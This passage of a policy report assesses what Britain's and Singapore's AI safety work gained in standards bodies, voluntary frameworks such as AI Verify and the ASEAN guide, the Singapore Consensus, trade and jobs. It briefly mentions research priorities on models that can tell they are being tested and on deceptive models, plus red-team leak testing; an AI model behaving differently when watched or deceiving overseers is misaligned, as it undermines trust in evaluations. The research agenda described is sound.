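The certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. It covers how an organisation manages AI in general, whereas the Act sets legal requirements that a particular system, such as a CV-screening tool, must meet before it goes on sale. The standard's annex has 38 controls, and an organisation selects those that suit its situation. A company could hold a valid certificate and sell a hiring tool that had never been through the Act's conformity assessment.

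Even on quality management, where the two are closest, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves large gaps. BSI (2026) compared it with the duties in Article 17:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the organisation's processes, with controls it can select |
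| Procedures for managing data | Controls it can select |
| Monitoring a system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in customers buying both documents. But the gaps are real, and they explain why JTC 21 wrote a new standard instead of adopting the ISO one. A certified company can still reuse many of its records when preparing for the Act.

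This limits what a country can gain by leading work in SC 42. A Canadian was convenor of the group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that companies around the world now use. But in Europe, where AI law has the heaviest penalties, the standard couldn't give companies the legal protection they most wanted.

### Britain's code goes to ETSI

Britain's clearest success came in cybersecurity. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice for the security of AI systems, which the science and technology ministry had prepared with the National Cyber Security Centre. The code covers threats such as tampering with training data and prompts designed to extract secrets from a model. The government said it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

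ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, less than three months later. A committee starting from scratch could not have worked so fast. The specification kept all 13 of the British principles, in the same order and under nearly the same titles. They range from training staff about AI threats to disposing of data and models safely, and include securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and monitoring how a system behaves. Many of the detailed provisions are also close to the British wording. One visible change is from "your" system to "the" system, which suits a text meant for general use.

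In January 2026, six years after Britain left the EU, ETSI announced that national standards bodies had voted to make the British text a full European Standard, EN 304 223. This was a harder test of Britain's influence than the specification, because countries with no stake in the British code had to approve it.

ETSI's EN 304 223 has less legal weight than its title may suggest. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the AI Act's standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, has been writing a separate cybersecurity standard. A company that follows the British-derived ETSI standard may be well prepared for the Act but can't presume that it complies.

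Britain has less say over the standards that do carry that presumption. BSI still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can help with drafting. But under a 2022 EU regulation, only national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area can make the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. CEN's members must also adopt its standards as their own, so BSI has had to adopt *BS EN 18286:2026*, a standard for complying with an EU law, even though that law does not apply in Britain.

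The AI code's success probably owes little to Bletchley, because Britain had already turned a code on another subject into an international standard. In October 2018 it published 13 guidelines for smart devices such as cameras and speakers. ETSI made them a technical specification four months later and a European Standard in 2020. Singapore then drew on that standard for its security labels on smart devices, and in 2024 three of the guidelines became legal requirements in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre worked on both codes, and in 2023 the science and technology ministry took over digital policy from the ministry that had published the smart-device code. British officials therefore knew how to take a code through ETSI, and ETSI's members knew that a British draft could work. Britain's safety leadership may still have made those members more willing to take up AI.

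Britain also built up its capacity for standards work before it led on frontier safety. The AI Standards Hub opened in October 2022 under the Alan Turing Institute, with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory as partners. It trains people to take part in writing AI standards and keeps a public database of them, which can help a small company hear about a draft while there is still time to change it. This work prepares British firms to seek influence over standards, but it isn't evidence of how often they get it.

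### Singapore's proposal

Singapore has taken a more direct route into SC 42. In April 2026 it hosted the committee's 17th plenary, the first in Southeast Asia, and put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the meeting was expected to bring together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including some from the United States, China and Britain.

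Those figures show that Singapore is a capable host, but they are normal for SC 42, whose plenaries usually draw about 250 people. The committee meets twice a year, has met in cities including Beijing, Dublin and Delhi, and regularly gets offers from other hosts. The host doesn't get an extra vote. The side events may matter more, because Singapore and ANSI ran a workshop to improve other Southeast Asian countries' standards skills, and delegates from those countries may later support projects that Singapore proposes.

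The proposed standard is better evidence of influence. It covers benchmarking, in which testers give every system the same tasks and score the answers, and red teaming, in which they attack a system to find its weaknesses. If two laboratories test a customer-service chatbot with different prompts and scoring rules, a buyer can't compare their results, so the standard would set out common methods. It builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and trials of commercial testing. If other countries accept the draft, methods that Singapore developed for its own companies will influence how laboratories elsewhere test AI.

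Others had been working towards the subject before Singapore proposed what it calls the first international standard of its kind. SC 42's 2024 plan already listed red teaming of large language models as a possible part of the same series. In 2025, both convenors of the joint testing group responsible for the series came from Britain's national body. Singapore therefore supplied a draft for work that British experts were already running.

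It is too early to know how much of Singapore's draft will remain in the final standard. ISO/IEC 42001 took just over three years from project approval to publication, and at a similar pace the testing standard would be published in 2029. Methods for testing generative AI will probably have changed a lot by then, so the committee may replace much of the original text for reasons unrelated to Singapore's standing.

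### Who holds the posts?

If leading on safety brought influence, Britain and Singapore should have gained posts in SC 42 as their reputations grew. The table counts the officers listed in the committee's 2024 and 2025 plans and the project editors it reappointed in October 2020.

| National body | Project editors, 2020 | Leadership posts, 2024 | Leadership posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 3 | 4 |
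| Ireland | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **15** | **19** |

Three years before the Bletchley summit, Britain had more editorships than any other country, and its number of leadership posts didn't grow between 2024 and 2025. The United States gained a post in the year its government turned against international safety work. ANSI also provides the secretariat, and the American chair's term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Ireland, which few people would call a leader on AI safety, has as many posts as the United States.

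The EU itself has no seat, but its member states held six posts in 2025, more than any single country. Four of the six were Ireland's, so the total may be due more to Irish experts than to the AI Act. The counts are also so small that a single resignation could change a country's rank, and one Irish expert held two of the posts.

China has a larger role in SC 42 than its one post suggests. The *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, counts more than 100 Chinese experts in the committee. They have led six published standards, about 15% of the committee's total by September 2025, and are leading five more, about 8% of its active projects. The report gives no equivalent figures for the United States. It names China as convenor of the group on data, but SC 42's own list names an American.

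SESEC (2025) reported that China's AI standards committee planned to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and seek leadership roles in governance and trustworthiness. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC as a whole, while American engagement and leadership have levelled off or declined. In SC 42, the United States still holds the most senior posts, partly because it was there when the committee began.

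These patterns fit long-standing capacity and company resources better than safety leadership. Employers usually pay for the time experts spend in working groups, and large companies can do that for years. In China, Alibaba Cloud employees contribute to SC 42's project on the risks of generative AI. A testing institute has knowledge that such a group needs, but its staff must take time away from testing models to attend meetings about wording. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that safety institutes had been largely absent from SC 42, although they had more technical expertise in AI than most of the committee's members.

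Safety work can still give a country something worth proposing. Singapore's draft came out of several years of building testing tools, and a country without that experience could not easily have written it. Britain's institute has comparable knowledge of frontier models, but it gave its best-known contribution, Inspect, to other testers as free software instead of taking it through a standards committee. That was much faster, but regulators do not have to accept a test just because it was run with Inspect.

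A state that leads an international standards project may not follow the resulting standard itself. China leads SC 42's work on generative AI risks, and in December 2025 Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the same subject. They planned to use the international draft's framework but change the technical content so much that the national standard wouldn't count as an adoption of the international one. SESEC reports that many of them wanted to publish the Chinese version before the international one was finished.

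## What has Singapore gained from its voluntary frameworks?

Singapore's clearest gain is in its own region, where the ASEAN guide to AI governance follows the structure of Singapore's framework. Singapore has also twice persuaded American and Chinese researchers to put their names to a shared list of safety problems. It is much harder to find a company or government outside Southeast Asia that behaves differently because of Singapore.

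### Early, usable and compatible

Singapore has only six million people, so few developers would redesign a model to keep selling it there. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital minister told AI researchers that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and might never control the frontier of the technology (Teo, 2026). She wanted Singapore to compete on trust instead, and said small countries could influence international norms if they worked together.

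Singapore publishes guidance early, keeps it compatible with other countries' frameworks so that companies don't have to choose between them, and hosts meetings that rival countries will attend. This makes it a norm entrepreneur in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, though it relies more on checklists and software than on dramatic warnings.

The guidance is voluntary, but Singapore's regulators have strong powers under other laws. Lim notes in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that the financial regulator imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine institutions in July 2025, and that Parliament took about five weeks in 2024 to ban deepfakes of election candidates. Banks in Singapore therefore have reason to take their regulator's advice seriously. A country that copied the guidance but lacked similar regulators would probably gain less from it. Allen and colleagues also warn that the approach may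 not work as well elsewhere.

*AI Governance in Singapore* (Verstappen, 2025), a brief for the Dutch government, finds that Singapore can update its guidance quickly but can't enforce it as the EU can enforce its law. Singapore consulted Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business when it developed AI Verify. The brief reports a common criticism that such collaboration gives the most influence to companies, who have the least interest in regulation.

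### How AI Verify tests a lender

AI Verify starts from 11 principles, such as transparency, fairness and security, and turns each into things a company can do and document. In a transparency example from AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the desired outcome is that people affected by an AI system know its purpose, limits and risks. To achieve this, the company writes a policy on how it communicates with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. The current version has 106 such checks.

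AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) follows a fictional lender, ABC Company, whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. Of the 85 checks in an earlier version of AI Verify, ABC answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It met three of the eight transparency checks and missed three. One gap was that it had not fully told applicants about the purpose, limits and risks of its decisions. The report suggests that ABC ask applicants whether they get enough information.

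AI Verify's software then ran three tests on the model itself.

| Principle | What the software does | ABC's result |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Ranks the factors that drive the predictions | The top eight include income, age, gender and race |
| Robustness | Alters the test data and measures accuracy again | Accuracy falls from 50% to 26% |
| Fairness | Compares how reliable the predictions are for different groups | Gaps of 0.6 to 4 percentage points between the two genders |

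The sample report calls the fall in accuracy large and suggests training the model on noisier data. It lets ABC decide whether the fairness gaps are acceptable, and if ABC thinks they are, it need do nothing more. The report doesn't comment on the robustness test's starting accuracy of 50%, which is about what a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The data are made up, so the figure isn't evidence about real lenders, but the lack of comment illustrates a deliberate choice in AI Verify's design. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* explains that AI Verify sets no thresholds and gives no pass or fail mark. If ABC shows its report to a customer, the customer has to judge whether the 29 unmet checks matter.

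A "yes" also means only that ABC has a document, not that its staff follow it. ABC fills in the answers itself unless it brings in an outside tester. In May 2026, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testers because companies had been asking whom they could trust.

The software covers only three of the 11 principles and, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, works on models that process tables or images. Chatbots are harder to test. Singapore extended the checks to generative AI in May 2025, and earlier that year it launched a pilot that paired companies with specialist testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025) describes one case, in which a German testing firm examined a product that Unique, a maker of AI agents, had built for financial companies. The two firms struggled to find adequate test data, including correct answers to compare the product's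 answers with. They also had trouble collecting the personal details needed to test whether the product treated some groups of customers worse than others.

### What a crosswalk saves

In October 2023, Singapore and NIST, the American standards agency, published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's risk management framework. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks so that a company can use the same evidence for both.

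Suppose ABC wants to sell its model to an American bank that follows NIST's framework. The bank asks how ABC meets NIST's second "Govern" category, which is about giving the right teams responsibility, authority and training. The table in NIST (2023) matches that category to AI Verify's checks on accountability, security, data governance and human oversight. ABC already has documents for those checks, so it can send them to the bank instead of writing new ones.

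The tables that match AI Verify to NIST's framework save a lot of searching but little judgement. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches AI Verify to 212 actions that NIST suggests for generative AI. A single accountability check is listed beside 19 of them, and passing it can hardly prove that a company has carried out all 19, so someone still has to read both texts and fill the gaps. The 2023 table also leaves out AI Verify's software tests because NIST's framework has no equivalent. A company could still use the test results to support what it tells an American customer.

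A crosswalk has no legal force. Both frameworks are voluntary, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that listing a crosswalk implies neither endorsement nor complete coverage. AI Verify Foundation wrote that the 2025 mapping would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", but neither framework creates any obligations. A crosswalk also differs from mutual recognition, in which one government accepts a test done under another's rules. Lim reports that Singapore and the United States are working towards mutual recognition.

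The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the crosswalk's practical relevance to companies active in both countries "cannot be overstated". That seems too generous, because the table leaves so much for readers to work out themselves. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* makes the narrower claim that the 2023 crosswalk was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another. Being first brought Singapore little lasting advantage, since Japan and South Korea have crosswalks to NIST's framework too.

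The direction of influence is also unclear. Singapore has matched AI Verify to NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, and neither changed as a result. An American company that follows NIST's framework has no reason to look at AI Verify unless a customer in Singapore asks for it. Compatibility makes Singapore's framework easier to adopt, but this helps only if companies have another reason to adopt it.

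### The ASEAN guide

Southeast Asia offers better evidence of influence. ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, four years after the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. Singapore's framework divides a company's work into four parts:

- Internal governance, such as deciding who is responsible for an AI system.
- The level of human involvement in decisions.
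- Operations, including data and the upkeep of models.
- Communication with customers and others affected.

The ASEAN guide has the same four parts as Singapore's framework, in the same order. It also uses the same method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Such a specific overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Singapore's framework has two guiding principles, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. The ASEAN guide has seven and, unlike the framework, advises governments as well as companies. It also proposed a regional working group on AI governance, which Singapore chairs. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials, the group oversees ASEAN's AI projects and deals with partners such as the United States, Japan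 and the World Bank. Singapore helped write the guide and, as chair, now has a large say in the work that follows from it.

ASEAN would probably have published some guide even without Singapore, since it could have adapted the OECD's principles. But the guide might have come later and would surely have looked different.

The guide has less effect on what governments do. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) reports that Singapore provides training and other support to Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. Vietnam had that support and the ASEAN guide, but still passed a binding law that looks more like the EU's. Lim notes that binding rules are emerging in several parts of the region. If they spread, companies will turn to those laws first, and the guide will matter mainly where they leave gaps.

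The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a regional trade agreement that ASEAN planned to sign in late 2026, may show whether Singapore can get more than shared wording. Lim writes that assurance "is worth little if no one else honours it", and thinks the agreement's provisions on common standards could help countries accept one another's AI tests, if the final text goes that far. Otherwise companies may have to pay for a separate audit in each country.

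### A playbook for small states

Singapore has also sought followers outside Asia through the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that it founded in 1992 and that now has just over 100 members. In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook for the group. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) describes the playbook as a compilation of members' AI strategies. Forbes and colleagues describe it as an extension of Singapore's own principles to frontier models, which would give Singapore a stronger claim to influence.

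Working with Rwanda probably made the playbook more acceptable to African governments than a text from Singapore alone would have been. Officials in small ministries can use it to learn how similar countries found staff or chose priorities. But because the playbook collects many countries' experience, any law that draws on it will show little of Singapore's own influence, and there is little public evidence so far that any government has changed its policy because of it.

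### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore made its most ambitious effort to bring rivals together after the Paris summit of February 2025, which had left governments looking divided over safety. On 26 April, Singapore gathered more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on which safety problems most needed research. Kroet reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people, and that participants came from the United States, China and the EU. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the resulting text, said Paris had given the false impression that people disagreed about safety, and that Singapore was "clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

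The first Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published that May, had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026 and published a new edition in July. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth part on society's resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its recommendations include:

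- **Assessing risks:** develop tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it.
- **Building systems:** filter weapons-related material out of training data, and find safeguards for open-weight models that survive retraining.
- **Control:** check that AI systems used to supervise other AI systems are themselves trustworthy.
- **Resilience:** repair software flaws faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and share reports of serious incidents.

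More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee came from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. All took part as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

Government bodies were less evenly represented. Their contributors came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, and a research academy under China's industry ministry. No contributor was listed as working for an American government agency. Singapore can bring American and Chinese companies and scientists together, but bringing the two governments together is harder.

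The focus on safety research also made agreement easier. Casper and Mindermann compare this research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. A company gives up little by agreeing that someone should study how to detect a deceptive model, and the Consensus doesn't include the much more demanding commitment to delay a release until that research is finished.

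Singapore may have gained some power over the scientific agenda. IMDA, its digital regulator, supplied most of the secretariat, and the 2026 edition came with a companion report on AI agents. The report's ten principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and keeping the ability to interrupt it. Singapore's own framework on agents, published that January, gave similar advice. But companies everywhere were starting to use agents, so the scientists might well have chosen the subject anyway.

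### Did the Consensus change anyone's plans?

The organisers and the writers hoped the Consensus would influence research funding. Teo said in May 2026 that she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the projects the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name the funders or give amounts.

Two funding programmes followed the first edition, but neither is clearly a result of it. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025, two months after the first edition, with backers including Canada's institute and Anthropic. An international fund of that size usually takes longer than two months to set up, and UK AISI explained it by the need for methods that will still work on more capable systems. Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore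 to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). That sum covers far more than safety, and Singapore was already funding AI research.

There is no public sign that a named funder changed its plans because of the Singapore Consensus, perhaps partly because its list of priorities is so long. The 2026 edition has priorities for seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, and a funder could find support in it for almost any serious safety project. A shorter list would have been harder to agree on but would have given funders more reason to change their plans.

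Incident reporting is the most promising case of influence on a government, although the government is Singapore's own. The July edition lists shared reporting among the needs that recur across all its policy areas. In a September speech, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said countries could agree on reporting even if their laws differed (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Trump's AI task force and Burnham also took up incident reporting that autumn. Singapore was not following them, but they had their own reasons and may not have been influenced by Singapore.

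Singapore has also begun to look beyond voluntary guidance. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that countries should consider a convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an international body to set common technical standards. He presented the convention as one option to explore, and Singapore is not yet campaigning for it. Still, the proposal suggests that the government does not expect voluntary frameworks to deal with the loss of control of AI.

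### Testing with other institutes

Singapore has found a useful speciality in testing AI in Asian languages. An earlier exercise brought together experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, China, India, Japan and South Korea to look for failures in how advanced models handled regional languages and values. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a web page that accompanies the document, describes two more recent projects. In one, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI products leak data in English and regional languages, and found that protections were inconsistent and often inadequate in languages other than English. In the other, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether AI agents could do routine work without leaking sensitive information.

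Neighbours have a practical reason to join these tests. A Thai bank can't assume that a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request in Thai just because it refuses in English, and an American or British tester may not speak Thai well enough to check. Singapore also needs its neighbours' help, so the work gives it partners more than followers.

Unlike Britain's pre-release tests, Singapore's don't depend on Washington's consent, because Singapore can learn a lot from products already on sale. Singapore is also seeking closer ties with developers. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported an agreement with Microsoft on frontier safety in June. Britain's institute had announced its own partnership with Microsoft a month earlier, so Singapore's agreement was not a special privilege.

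### Claims and users

Forbes and colleagues write that Singapore's strategy, frameworks, playbook and toolkit have made it "a global reference point for AI governance". Their evidence is mostly a list of what Singapore has published and hosted, which gives little indication of how many people use that work.

Membership figures have a similar weakness. The AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the toolkit, opened in June 2023 with more than 60 member companies. Joining takes far less work than testing products, and a member may never run a test. It is hard to know how many people use the free software, as with Britain's Inspect. The pilot's case studies are better evidence, because the companies in them spent time on tests and reported difficulties. But companies that volunteer for a pilot are probably more interested in testing than most.

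Texts that others have adopted are the strongest evidence of Singapore's influence, and the ASEAN guide is the clearest example. Singapore's draft for an international standard on testing generative AI could become another if other countries accept it. AI Verify could gain users without any new law. Lim expects some voluntary guidance to become a requirement when insurers or customers start asking for it. If a foreign insurer offered lower premiums to companies with an AI Verify report, that would be strong evidence that someone outside Singapore valued the test.

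### Does neutrality still pay?

Singapore's approach depends on getting on with both Washington and Beijing, which is becoming harder. *Singapore's AI Moment*, a late-2025 consultancy note to clients by Ngiow, Mah and Kang, points out that Japan and South Korea are tying their AI industries more closely to the United States. It asks how a neutral hub that relies on its credibility in governance can keep its influence as countries form blocs. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani calls steering between the two powers perhaps the most daunting of Singapore's challenges.

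A Malaysian hospital that buys its chips, model and cloud service from American suppliers will probably get its safety rules from them too, so a voluntary guide that fits every country's framework will add little. If most of the region buys this way, or buys everything from China, Singapore's effort to stay compatible with both the United States and China will matter less.

Singapore was among the first to sign Pax Silica, the American initiative on chips and minerals, and China has since invited Singapore to join its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported in September that Singapore was considering the invitation and that ASEAN had no common position on either project. Singapore's neutrality therefore means working with both sides. Chairing ASEAN's working group hasn't enabled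 it to unite the region on them.

The best reply to this doubt is that neutral hosts become more valuable as they become scarcer. RSIS notes that Singapore hosts big American and Chinese technology firms and is nicknamed "Digital Switzerland". If more countries choose a side, there will be fewer places where researchers from Anthropic and Huawei can meet comfortably.

This argument is stronger for meetings than for guidance, because rivals that have their own rules may still need a neutral place to talk but don't need neutral guidance. Singapore also has competition as a host, since the next AI summit will be in Geneva, and Norway and Finland organised the October leaders' meeting. The United States and China were trying to set up their own dialogue on AI safety in September. If they succeed, they may have less need for an intermediary, though their scientists and companies might still want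 one.

Choosing a side might not make Singapore safer either. RSIS quotes an AI developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Less than a year later, the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to turn off two of its models. Even Britain got no exemption, so there is little reason to think Singapore would have gotten one if it had given up its ties with China.

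## Has safety leadership brought trade, investment or jobs?

Britain, the EU and Singapore hoped that safety work would bring business, but there is little sign so far that it has. No government appears to accept another's AI tests in place of its own. AI companies have opened offices in London and Singapore, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety policy. About 12,500 people work in Britain's industry for checking AI systems, but most of those jobs probably predate the Bletchley summit, and the large forecasts for the industry rest on generous assumptions.

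### One test for two markets

A company that sells in two countries saves the most money when one test satisfies both governments. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the results of tests done by approved bodies in the other country. The two countries don't need the same rules. A laboratory in Singapore could test a hiring tool against EU law, and French officials would treat the result as if it came from a French laboratory. The EU has long had agreements like this with the United States and Japan for products such as telecoms equipment.

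A crosswalk like Singapore's does much less than recognition, because it doesn't require any official to accept the first test. A common standard comes closer, because two laboratories using the same method should get comparable results. But recognition also requires a way to identify competent laboratories and a legal promise to accept their results.

*Article 39* of the EU's AI Act lets bodies from outside the EU certify high-risk AI systems if the bodies meet the Act's requirements and their country has an agreement with the EU. Under *Recital 127*, the European Commission should pursue such agreements, but it does not appear to have concluded one for AI. There has been little urgency because the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 and require an independent check for only some products.

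Britain and Singapore also have little to offer in return. Mutual recognition saves companies money by removing a compulsory second test, but neither country has a general AI law that requires one. Their frameworks are voluntary and place little burden on foreign companies, so a German company gains nothing if Singapore accepts its certificate.

### What the trade agreements promise

A digital trade agreement between Singapore and the EU took effect in February 2026. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, unjustified rules that keep data inside a country, and forced transfers of source code, according to the European Commission's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* includes an article on standards and conformity assessment, but in the text negotiators settled in 2024, the two sides promised only to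 try to use arrangements for recognising each other's results. That text mentions AI as a subject for cooperation and lets regulators and official testing bodies demand source code when they check a product. Each side therefore keeps its right to test products and does not have to accept the other's results.

Singapore's safety work probably did little to win this agreement, which mostly concerns ordinary online commerce and builds on a free trade agreement that took effect in 2019, three years before AI Verify.

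On 14 November, ministers signed the ASEAN agreement that Lim hoped might help countries accept one another's AI tests, according to Cepeda (2026) in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. The agreement is binding, sets common rules in several areas, including AI, and takes effect after 180 days, in May 2027. But Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible first projects. Before the signing, techUK wrote in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* that it expected the agreement to include mutual recognition of national data protection frameworks, which would be a useful precedent for AI.

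A common ASEAN test for AI may come first. DPEX Network's *ASEAN’s New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence* describes a planned regional framework for testing and benchmarking AI, developed by the working group chaired by Singapore. The new trade agreement lets willing countries go ahead without the rest, and Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. If Singapore can agree with even two neighbours to accept each other's test results, its companies will gain a real trade benefit from its safety work.

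Singapore's arrangements with Britain are looser. In November 2024 their safety institutes agreed to do joint research and work towards shared policies, standards and guidance, according to the UK government's *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade* (2024). A year later their financial regulators agreed to test AI products together and share what they learned, as QA Financial's *FCA and MAS partner to advance AI testing and regulatory QA standards* reported. A bank that takes part may find it easier to satisfy the second regulator, but neither regulator has promised to accept the other's conclusions.

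Singapore and Britain are also working on ways to identify good AI testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) says Singapore's accreditation programme was due to start by the third quarter of 2026. In Britain, the national accreditation service has been piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) suggests that accreditation could help British testers enter foreign markets because it relies on international standards, but adds that few suitable standards exist yet.

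### Offices in London and Singapore

OpenAI announced in June 2023 that its first office outside the United States would be in London, and praised the city's talent. Sunak had given his speech to technology founders about two weeks earlier. His attention may have helped, but the summit and the institute came later, so they can't have been the cause.

DeepMind's presence is a more likely reason for rival AI companies to open offices in London than Britain's safety leadership. DeepMind started there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. A rival that opens nearby can hire experienced researchers without asking them to move abroad. The English language and the universities also help. Tax is a weaker explanation, since Britain's main corporate rate of 25% is no lower than France's and well above Singapore's 17%.

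The largest sums are for data centres. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Microsoft pledged $30 billion for Britain over four years and Google pledged £5 billion over two. Data centres depend far more on land, electricity and planning permission than on a nearby testing institute, and Britain had promised faster planning decisions in "AI Growth Zones" in January 2025. Companies can also scale back a pledge or include spending they had already planned.

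President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France around the Paris summit of February 2025, where France turned the discussion away from catastrophic risk. Investors evidently didn't need a host known for safety. France could offer plenty of nuclear power, which matters a great deal for data centres.

OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024 and announced one in Singapore that October, noting how heavily Singaporeans used ChatGPT. Anthropic also chose Tokyo for its first Asian office, in 2025. Singapore's reputation for governance didn't make it either company's first choice in the region, though Japan is a much larger market.

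Singapore has also limited its data-centre industry to save land and power. It paused new data centres from 2019 until 2022 and has rationed growth since. The limits did not drive investors away, as Amazon's cloud business promised another S$12 billion for Singapore in May 2024. The same month, Microsoft promised US$2.2 billion to Malaysia, which has more land and no comparable reputation for AI safety.

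Singapore's policies may still attract some business by making the country predictable. Ngiow and colleagues tell clients that its clear priorities give investors predictability, but they also ask whether its AI ambitions are producing tangible results. A company could value that predictability without caring about AI Verify.

Britain's institute has more clearly attracted skilled people than investment. The Star reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, though pay below the senior leadership is capped at £145,000. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is an American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. The state currently pays these scarce specialists, though some may later start British companies.

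### The 12,500 jobs

AI assurance is the business of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result. It includes technical tests, audits, training and advice on how to manage AI. Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms sold such services in the country and employed 12,572 people. It put their gross value added, the value of what they produced minus what they bought from others, at £1.01 billion.

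Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Many of the 12,572 people therefore work for companies that build AI, and few customers would consider a developer's check of its own product independent. According to the government's 2025 roadmap, 161 assurance firms are based in Britain, which suggests that many of the 524 are foreign.

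DSIT found that Britain's assurance industry was larger relative to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. It linked Britain's prospects to venture capital and to strength in financial, business and professional services. London's auditors and consultants were selling advice on risk long before frontier models became a concern.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri give safety leadership much more credit. They describe an ecosystem that emerged around the AI Security Institute and Sunak's Bletchley summit, "creating 12,500 jobs". DSIT's report does not attribute the jobs to either, and the timing makes the link doubtful. Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind the estimate, completed its study in May 2024, six months after the summit, when the institute was still small. The three organisations that Cavanaugh and Camilleri name as examples (the Centre for the Governance of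 AI, Apollo Research and Faculty) all existed before Sunak announced the summit.

As early as 2021, a UK government roadmap proposed building an AI assurance industry modelled on cybersecurity, which employed 43,000 people in 2019.

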